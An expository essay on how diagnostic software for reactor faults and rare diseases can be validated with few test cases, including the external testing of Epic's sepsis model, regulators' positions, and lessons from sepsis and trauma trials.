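Developers of rare-disease programs can test them on thousands of published cases from around the world, but for many reactor faults nobody could collect even ten. Engineers can build a knowledge-based system without examples by writing the links between faults and symptoms by hand, but they still need examples to test it, just as they would for a data-driven system.

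Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what its designers specified, from validation, which checks that the specification is right for the plant or the patients. If a designer gives an arrow a probability of 0.8 and someone types 0.08, verification should catch the error. If the designer never thought of the arrow, the program still matches its specification, and only validation can reveal the omission.

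### What a perfect score proves

If a program diagnoses each case correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* cases right with probability *pⁿ*. This probability is 5 percent when *p* is 0.05^(1/*n*). That value is the one-sided 95 percent lower bound, the lowest *p* still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. The table gives this bound for the simulator test at Ningde and for four of the joint-pain diseases that Zhang and colleagues tested at Suining.

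| Test | Correct | True rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| Ningde, one run of each fault | 24 of 24 | 88% |
| Systemic sclerosis | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Polymyositis | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Adult Still's disease | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Brucellosis | 1 of 1 | 5% |

The Ningde figure is an average over 24 faults. For each fault, the evidence is one success in one trial, as with brucellosis.

Larger tests have the same weakness, but pooling the cases hides it. The shortness-of-breath model got 195 of 202 cases right, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 93 to 98 percent for its accuracy. But the 202 cases cover 28 diseases, about seven each, and the lowest score for any one disease was 80 percent. If that was eight cases out of ten, the true accuracy for that disease could be as low as 49 percent.

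Zhang and colleagues argue that ten test cases per disease are enough, because ten cases cover most of what there is to know about a disease and a correct knowledge base will give correct answers however many cases are tried. The second reason holds only if the knowledge base is correct, which the test is supposed to establish. And if one patient in 20 has an unusual form of the disease, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten has it.

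These bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the program will be used on. All seven hospitals that tested the models have China's highest hospital grade. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the results that DUCG would be almost as precise in any setting, but village clinics offer fewer tests and see patients earlier in their illness.

To show 99 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence, a program must diagnose 299 cases in a row correctly, or 473 cases with only one mistake. At the American rate, 299 steam-generator tube ruptures would take about 206,000 reactor-years to occur, or roughly five centuries with today's 417 reactors.

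The bounds are based only on the trials. An engineer who knows why a leak lowers the pressure has good reason to expect a program that has diagnosed one leak to be right more than 5 percent of the time. How much more depends on other evidence, which engineers can get from several substitutes for real faults.

### Simulated and inserted faults

Simulator runs are easy to repeat, so developers can vary the size of a fault, its timing and the state of the other equipment, which is a good way to find rules that interact badly. They can reduce the risk of tuning the program to the test by letting other people choose the faults, as at Braidwood, or by using a second simulator. Neither precaution exposes a mistake that everyone involved shares. More runs would not expose it either, because they only make the estimate of how well the program agrees with the simulator more precise.

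Engineers can test a diagnostic system by inserting faults into real equipment, which exposes the system to real noise, delays and missing signals. Operators at Argonne added 10°C to a temperature sensor's reading, and the developers at Lingdong did something similar by deleting signals from real records. But engineers can insert only harmless faults, which rules out rupturing a steam-generator tube. Inserted faults also tend to be more obvious than natural ones, since a sudden jump of 10°C is easier to notice than a drift of the same amount over a year. In medicine, a tester can alter a patient's record or have an actor describe the symptoms. Both methods depend on a written description of the disease, which may be the same one the program uses.

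### Replay and silent running

Replaying the records of past incidents is the best protection against a mistake shared by a diagnostic system and the simulator used to test it, because the readings come from the plant itself. If Babcock & Wilcox had compared its simulator with the readings from the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, it would have found the simulator's mistake about the pressurizer 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

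There are few incidents to replay, however, usually only one or two for each fault. The program's builders also tend to know these incidents well, as EPRI's engineers knew Three Mile Island. A fairer test would use incidents the builders have never studied, but these are hard to find because the industry studies every serious incident.

In silent running, the program receives live data, but the operators or doctors do not see its answers. This shows how often it raises false alarms, how it handles missing readings and whether it gets worse as the plant changes. By the 3/*N* rule, one year at one plant without a false alarm gives an upper bound of about three a year, and one year without any at 30 similar plants gives a bound of about one per plant every ten years. But even the 30 plants would probably have no tube rupture, so the trial would show almost nothing about whether the program can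 recognise one. It also can't show what people do with the answers. Doctors using RaDaR were often confident in wrong diagnoses, which only a trial that showed them its suggestions could reveal.

### What reviewers find and what they miss

Specialists can also read a written knowledge base line by line and spot errors such as an arrow that points the wrong way, a pressure limit copied from another plant, or a rare symptom marked as common. Software can help by finding rules that contradict each other, rules whose conditions can never all be true, and probabilities that add up to more than 1.

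Omissions are much harder to spot, because reviewers mostly react to what they are shown. Missing diseases caused most of the errors that DUCG's developers confirmed in clinics. Omissions probably made up a smaller share of the mistakes originally, since reviewers removed many wrong links before release, but the clinical errors do show which mistakes remain after review.

A better way to find omissions is to have a second team list the faults and links before seeing the first team's graph. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. Suppose the first team lists 40 links, the second lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 links, or 60 percent. If its 30 links are also 60 percent of all the links, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both.

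This estimate assumes that the teams work independently. Two teams from Babcock & Wilcox in 1978 would probably both have left out the link from a stuck relief valve to a rising level. Their close agreement would have made the graph look more complete than it was.

Learned systems have no list of links to read. Their explanations are a weaker substitute, because a plausible explanation may not match how the program reached its answer. According to Li and Groth, most benchmarks check only whether a program reproduces known fault labels under controlled conditions. They suggest also checking whether its reasoning fits a plausible fault mechanism, though they admit this is difficult for unseen faults.

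### The Epic sepsis model

Medicine has a well-documented case of a program that did much worse at a new site. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a program that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The program is closer to detection than to diagnosis, since it looks for only one condition. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

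In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis program on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported that the program scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63 percent, and chance would give 50. At the alert level the researchers used, the program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent). It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, about 12 percent of which involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

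Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise. Epic's program also used antibiotic orders as evidence. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects the doctor's suspicion.

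Epic disputed the study. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a higher alert level would suit attending physicians and nurses, because it would reduce false alarms. At that level, the model would also have missed more than 67 percent of the patients. The 63 percent figure would not change, because it doesn't depend on the alert level. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47 to 83 percent for the same measure in outside tests.

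Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The old version ran silently for comparison. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert level so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases.

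| Health system | Share with sepsis | Ranks a sepsis patient higher | Alert level needed (0–100) | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one had ranked patients correctly 65 to 84 percent of the time. But the sites still differed so much that if Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. The program also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. These were 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the program caught only about 42 percent of the total there.

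Patients counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so unrecognised cases are missing from the results. The new version's alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to order those tests and drugs. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

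Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the program locally before relying on it. As of August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The researchers could measure all this only because sepsis is common. Their 227,091 encounters included 7,401 cases. With a disease that affects one patient in 100,000, they would have had about two cases and could not have detected a fall in accuracy like the one in 2021.

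### What nuclear regulators ask for

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly state that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that a complex AI system is safe. Earlier test results can also become obsolete if the system keeps learning.

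The regulators' answer is to rely on the rest of the plant's design. They advise developers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, limit the program's possible outputs with conventional equipment, and make sure that an independent system can cope if the program fails. They sort uses by how serious a failure would be and how far the program acts by itself. The failure of a program that advises a control-room crew could be serious, but the crew can check its answers if there is time. The regulators recommend that the operator of such a program work out which existing standards apply and find other protection where none do. The paper says that it contains neither requirements nor guidance.

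The paper defines AI as technology that learns from data or experience, so a causal graph written entirely by hand seems to fall outside the definition. Such a graph would still have to meet the ordinary standards for nuclear software, and the 1996 IAEA meeting left unsolved the problem of how to validate it.

In 2024, a contractor reviewed the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and more than 500 of its guides for gaps in how they cover AI. It found eight types of possible gap, including periodic testing and software for critical uses. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists the contractor's recommendations, which include guidance on systematic testing to cover rare events. The NRC's working group preferred to write guidance in stages, topic by topic, and put new regulations among its least preferred options. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance,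 neither applicants nor reviewers can easily judge whether an application is complete. In November 2026, the NRC still described its existing framework as generally sufficient, with some areas that need clarification.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals instead of detailed rules. According to its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a plant that uses AI must show in its safety case that it has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable, as it must for any other equipment. The plant may need extra protection during early operation, until its staff understand how the program fails. ONR worked through two proposed uses with industry, both for classifying images, and found no fundamental conflict with the existing rules. It also noted that few plants anywhere use AI in operation, particularly for safety. A trial of image classifiers is weak evidence about accident diagnosis,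 where examples are much harder to get.

### What medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts have published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include keeping test data separate from training data, testing on patients like those the device will serve, and monitoring the device after release. Epic's first program shows why the last two matter.

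Not every diagnostic program needs the FDA's approval, however. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which favours programs whose reasoning people can read, such as DXplain.

European law is stricter. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs clinical evidence and a review by an independent body. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for such software, including that its test data represent the place where people will use it. If a system is built without training on data, as a hand-written graph is, the Act's rules on data quality apply only to its test sets. Such a system still has to be tested on suitable cases, which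 may not exist for a rare disease.

The American condition protects patients better from wrong suggestions than from missed diseases. A doctor can review the program's reasons for suggesting a disease, but has no reasons to review when the program leaves one out.

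## Which lessons from power plants hold for patients?

Doctors, like reactor crews, often have to support vital functions before they know the cause of the problem. But trials in patients with severe infections show that a treatment can improve patients' measurements and still increase deaths. Hospitals have had more difficulty adopting two other practices from nuclear plants, circulating reports of single events and limiting alarms to those that matter.

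Nuclear engineers themselves drew the comparison with medicine. Nelson likened a reactor crew to a doctor in 1982, and in 1985 the IAEA called a plant's key readings "symptoms", like those a doctor uses to diagnose an illness before treating it. That analogy fits an ordinary consultation, but the new procedures let operators act on the symptoms without identifying the fault, which is closer to what happens in an emergency room.

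### Airway, breathing, circulation

Trauma teams treat badly injured patients in a fixed order called the primary survey. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, describes five steps:

1. **Airway.** Check that air can reach the lungs. A quick test is to ask the patient's name, because a hoarse or gurgling answer suggests damage.
2. **Breathing.** Check that the lungs, ribs and diaphragm are moving air.
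3. **Circulation.** Check the pulse, skin and blood pressure, and control bleeding.
4. **Disability.** Check the brain and nerves.
5. **Exposure.** Undress the patient to look for hidden injuries, and keep them warm.

The trauma team treats a dangerous problem when it finds one, then starts again at the airway, because the patient's breathing may have worsened during treatment and the treatment itself can cause new damage. For example, placing a tube in a neck vein can puncture the space around a lung. Unbound Medicine's *ATLS Algorithms*, a summary of the standard trauma course, puts the greatest threat to life first and treats a definitive diagnosis as not immediately important. Reactor crews follow a very similar loop of safety functions.

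The order of the steps is also written knowledge, and it can be wrong. It came from cardiopulmonary resuscitation, but the review *x-ABC versus ABC* (2025) identifies severe bleeding as the most common cause of preventable death after an injury and cites recent evidence for treating it first. The American College of Surgeons has since added an "x", for severe external bleeding, before the airway step in its trauma course.

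The survey doesn't remove the need to diagnose, either. Low blood pressure after an accident usually means bleeding, so doctors give fluids and blood. But an injury high in the spinal cord can also lower it by cutting the nerves that keep blood vessels tight. Fluids may not help these patients, who typically need drugs that narrow the vessels. A slow heartbeat together with low pressure is the clue to a spinal injury. StatPearls warns that doctors may fix on bleeding because it is so common. The operators at Three Mile Island also had to combine two readings to see that the usual explanation was wrong.

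### Treating sepsis before finding the infection

Doctors usually start treating sepsis before a laboratory has identified the microbe. They give antibiotics that work against the likely microbes, and they support the circulation with fluids and with vasopressors, which narrow blood vessels.

In 2001 a trial at one American hospital tested a strict six-hour protocol for the circulation, called early goal-directed therapy. Staff put a catheter in a large vein near the heart and adjusted fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach targets for blood pressure, pressure in the vein and the oxygen left in the returning blood. In reactor terms, the protocol is symptom-oriented, because each reading has a limit and an action to bring it back within that limit. Patients treated under the protocol died much less often, and international guidelines adopted it.

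Three larger trials then tested the result. *Management of septic shock* (Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015) describes the American trial, ProCESS, as a test of whether the benefit would appear elsewhere and whether every part of the protocol was needed. ARISE ran mostly in Australia and New Zealand. *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports the English trial, ProMISe. The table combines their results with figures from a review, *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*. The trials counted deaths over different periods, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

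| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Died, protocol | Died, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 2001 | 1 | 263 | 44.3% | 56.9% |
| ProCESS | 31 | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE | 51 | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe | 56 | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

*Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus and colleagues, 2017) pooled the three later trials, which included 3,723 patients. Within 90 days, 24.9 percent of patients treated with the protocol had died, compared with 25.4 percent of those given usual care. The protocol did not help the sickest patients either. It also cost more and kept patients in intensive care slightly longer.

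These results are strong evidence against the detailed targets but little evidence about treating before diagnosing, because doctors did that in both groups. In ProMISe every patient received antibiotics before the researchers assigned them to a group. *Recognizing and managing sepsis*, by members of the ProCESS team, concludes that how doctors gave fluids and drugs made no difference as long as they gave them early, alongside early antibiotics. Usual care had probably improved since 2001, perhaps partly because doctors had adopted the useful parts of the protocol. According to NIHR's *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesn't improve outcomes*, a summary from Britain's public funder of health research, some parts of the protocol probably help, but it is unclear which. The patients in 2001 also seem to have been sicker. Their blood lactate, which rises when tissues are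 short of oxygen, averaged 7.7 millimoles per litre in the protocol group, against 4.8 in ProCESS.

The trials also involved diagnosis. Patients had to have a known or presumed infection, and ProMISe excluded people with a stroke, a heart attack or a drug overdose, among other conditions. Doctors stopped the protocol early for five of its 625 patients because they no longer thought those patients had sepsis.

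### When restoring a reading does harm

The clearest warning is a trial in Zambia of 209 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure, reported in *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017). Under the protocol, staff gave two litres of fluid within an hour and up to two more over the next four hours, with a drug to raise blood pressure and a transfusion if needed. They stopped the fluids if the patient's breathing worsened or a neck vein swelled.

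| After six hours | Protocol | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid received (median) | 3.5 litres | 2.0 litres |
| Systolic blood pressure (median) | 95 | 96 |
| Fall in lactate (median) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| **Died in hospital** | **48.1%** | **33.0%** |

Lactate fell further with the protocol, so a chart that used lactate to measure circulation would have shown the treatment working while more patients died. The trial was small, and the true difference in deaths could be anywhere from 2 to 28 percentage points. Nearly 90 percent of the patients had HIV, and all but one were on ordinary wards without ventilators, so the result may not apply to a well-equipped intensive care unit.

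It fits a larger trial, however, called FEAST, which included more than 3,000 African children with severe fever and poor circulation (*Fluids in sepsis*, McMullan and Silversides, 2026). Within 48 hours, 7.3 percent of the children who received no rapid dose of fluid died, compared with 10.5 percent of those given salt water and 10.6 percent of those given a protein solution. A better diagnosis would not have made the treatment beneficial, because *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, a follow-up analysis, reports no benefit for any working diagnosis, including sepsis and malaria.

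The physiology explains some of this. A reactor that is losing water needs more, and engineers can calculate how much. A patient with sepsis has low blood pressure partly because the vessels have widened and begun to leak. Extra fluid raises the heart's output for an hour or so, then escapes into the tissues, where it causes swelling that makes it harder for oxygen to reach the cells. McMullan and Silversides also describe a trap much like the one at Three Mile Island. Too much fluid raises the pressure in the kidneys' veins, which reduces urine output. A doctor may take this as a sign of too little fluid and give more.

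The lesson about vital functions therefore holds, but each action has to be shown to work in patients. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. The median number of days spent alive and out of hospital was 76 of the next 90 in both groups. Fluid built up in the lungs of 5.0 percent of the patients given more fluid and 0.6 percent of the others.

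The current international guideline, from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), lets the urgency decide how much diagnosis comes first.

| Patient's condition | Advice on antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Shock, and sepsis at least possible | Give immediately, ideally within one hour |
| Sepsis probable or definite, no shock | Give immediately, ideally within one hour |
| Sepsis possible, no shock | Investigate quickly, and give within three hours if infection still seems likely |
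| Infection unlikely, no shock | Hold off and keep watching |

Doctors should then keep looking for other explanations and stop the antibiotics if they find one, much as a reactor crew makes a fresh diagnosis after restoring a safety function. The advice is sensible, but the panel rated the evidence for all four rows as very low certainty. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, report that critics worry protocols built on such evidence discourage doctors from judging each patient individually.

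### Passing on single cases

The IAEA wanted plants to review their procedures after significant events elsewhere, particularly at plants of the same type, and to redo the calculations whenever a real accident proved them wrong. A single near miss, like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio, can teach a lot because reactors of one design behave alike. The same kind of valve can stick at a plant in Pennsylvania and have the same effect on the gauges.

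Hospitals collect incident reports too, but a missed diagnosis is much harder to report than a stuck valve, which engineers eventually find. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital, or die with the wrong disease on the record, and then nobody knows there was an incident. Reporting works better for events that staff can see, such as a fall or a wrong dose. DUCG's developers had the same problem in Chinese clinics, where they could count only the errors that clinicians noticed.

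Sharing cases is most useful for rare diseases. Suppose three people in the world have the same undescribed disease, and each goes to one of 100 specialist centres at random. The chance that any two end up at the same centre is only about 3 percent, so each patient will probably be the only case at their centre, and the doctors there will learn nothing general about the disease. Matchmaker Exchange links databases so that a doctor can enter a patient's features or a suspect gene and search for similar patients registered elsewhere. A second patient with the same damaged gene and the same unusual features is good evidence that the gene is the cause, though a match on the gene alone is much weaker evidence. DeepRare also benefits from looking up similar cases, but it searches solved ones, while Matchmaker Exchange can connect undiagnosed patients.

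A single case can prove that a disease exists or that a failure is possible, but it can't show that a treatment works. Even the 2001 sepsis trial, which enrolled 263 patients at one hospital, poorly predicted the results at 138 others.

### Fewer alarms and the right readings

The IAEA expected good procedures to "bring order out of the possible confusion caused by numerous simultaneous alarms." Intensive care staff face the same confusion every day. Bedside monitors sound when a heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a limit, and a patient rolling over or a sensor slipping can set them off. Staff who hear mostly false alarms start to respond slowly or turn the sound down, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

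The arithmetic for patient alarms is the same as for rare faults in a reactor. Suppose a unit has 20 patients with five monitored signals each, and each signal gives two false alarms a day. That makes 200 false alarms a day, or about one every seven minutes. If there are two real emergencies a day, 99 percent of the alarms are false. A short delay before each alarm would prevent those triggered by readings that soon return to normal, and checking signals against each other would remove others. For example, if the heart trace goes flat but the blood-pressure line still shows a pulse, a loose electrode is the likely cause. A delay also makes the warning later when the emergency is real, so how long a delay is safe depends on the signal. Newer prediction programs have the same problem. Most alerts from the updated Epic sepsis model were still false.

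Doctors have found it harder than reactor engineers to agree on which few readings matter. The engineers could derive theirs from physics, which fixes the temperature at which water boils at a given pressure. The sepsis trials effectively tested whether the oxygen level in a central vein is one of the key readings for the circulation, and found no benefit from using it to guide treatment. A simpler sign may work better. McMullan and Silversides describe a recent trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which doctors adjusted treatment to capillary refill time, the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. Patients received less fluid than with usual care and did better on a combined measure of death, time on life support and time in hospital.

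A shorter list isn't always better. To spot sepsis in hospital, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends scores that combine four or more signs over qSOFA, which uses three. It also warns against confirming or excluding sepsis on any single test.

### How patients differ from plants

**The body has no design drawings.** The program PRO-AID can trace a mismatch to a pump because it has the piping diagram, but physiologists have to infer the body's diagram and are still revising it. They long taught that fluid leaves the smallest blood vessels at one end and returns at the other. McMullan and Silversides explain that most of it is now thought to return through the lymphatic system, which changes what a doctor should expect from an infusion. Reactor engineers can also have the wrong model, as Babcock & Wilcox did, but they can check it against equations and a plant that people built.

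Medicine often has many more cases to learn from than nuclear power does. Sepsis kills an estimated 48,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, so researchers can learn from data and run randomized trials, which nobody can do with reactor accidents. The sepsis trial ProMISe needed about 1,260 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40 to 32 percent. A trial of that size is impossible for a disease with 60 patients in the whole country. Doctors treating such a disease have to reason from physiology and a few cases, so their position is much closer to that of nuclear engineers.

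Patients vary more than reactors. Reactors of one design differ in age and maintenance, but patients with one diagnosis may have different underlying illnesses. *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* divides 543 patients from the ProCESS sepsis trial into two biological types, containing 12 and 88 percent of them. If a treatment cut the death rate by 10 percentage points in the small group and raised it by 1.4 in the large one, the trial would show almost no overall effect. Nobody has shown that this happened with the sepsis protocol, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that an average result applies to every patient.

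**Unreliable labels.** After a reactor accident, engineers can usually open up a failed valve and see what broke, but a recorded diagnosis is often only a doctor's best opinion. Suppose ten of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and doctors miss five of them and wrongly diagnose it in one in 1,000 of the others. The records then list about 15 patients with the disease, about ten of them wrongly. A program trained on these records would learn what the disease looks like mostly from people who don't have it.

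Diagnostic programs for plants can often assume that there is only one fault, but a patient can have several diseases at once. In the Zambian trial, 49 percent of the patients had pneumonia as an admitting diagnosis, 63 percent had suspected tuberculosis and 38 percent had both. If the two were unrelated, about 31 percent would have had both. The excess is not surprising, because most of the patients had HIV, which makes both infections more likely. A program that assumed a single disease would have been wrong about many of these patients, and a doctor who stopped looking after finding the pneumonia could have left the tuberculosis untreated.
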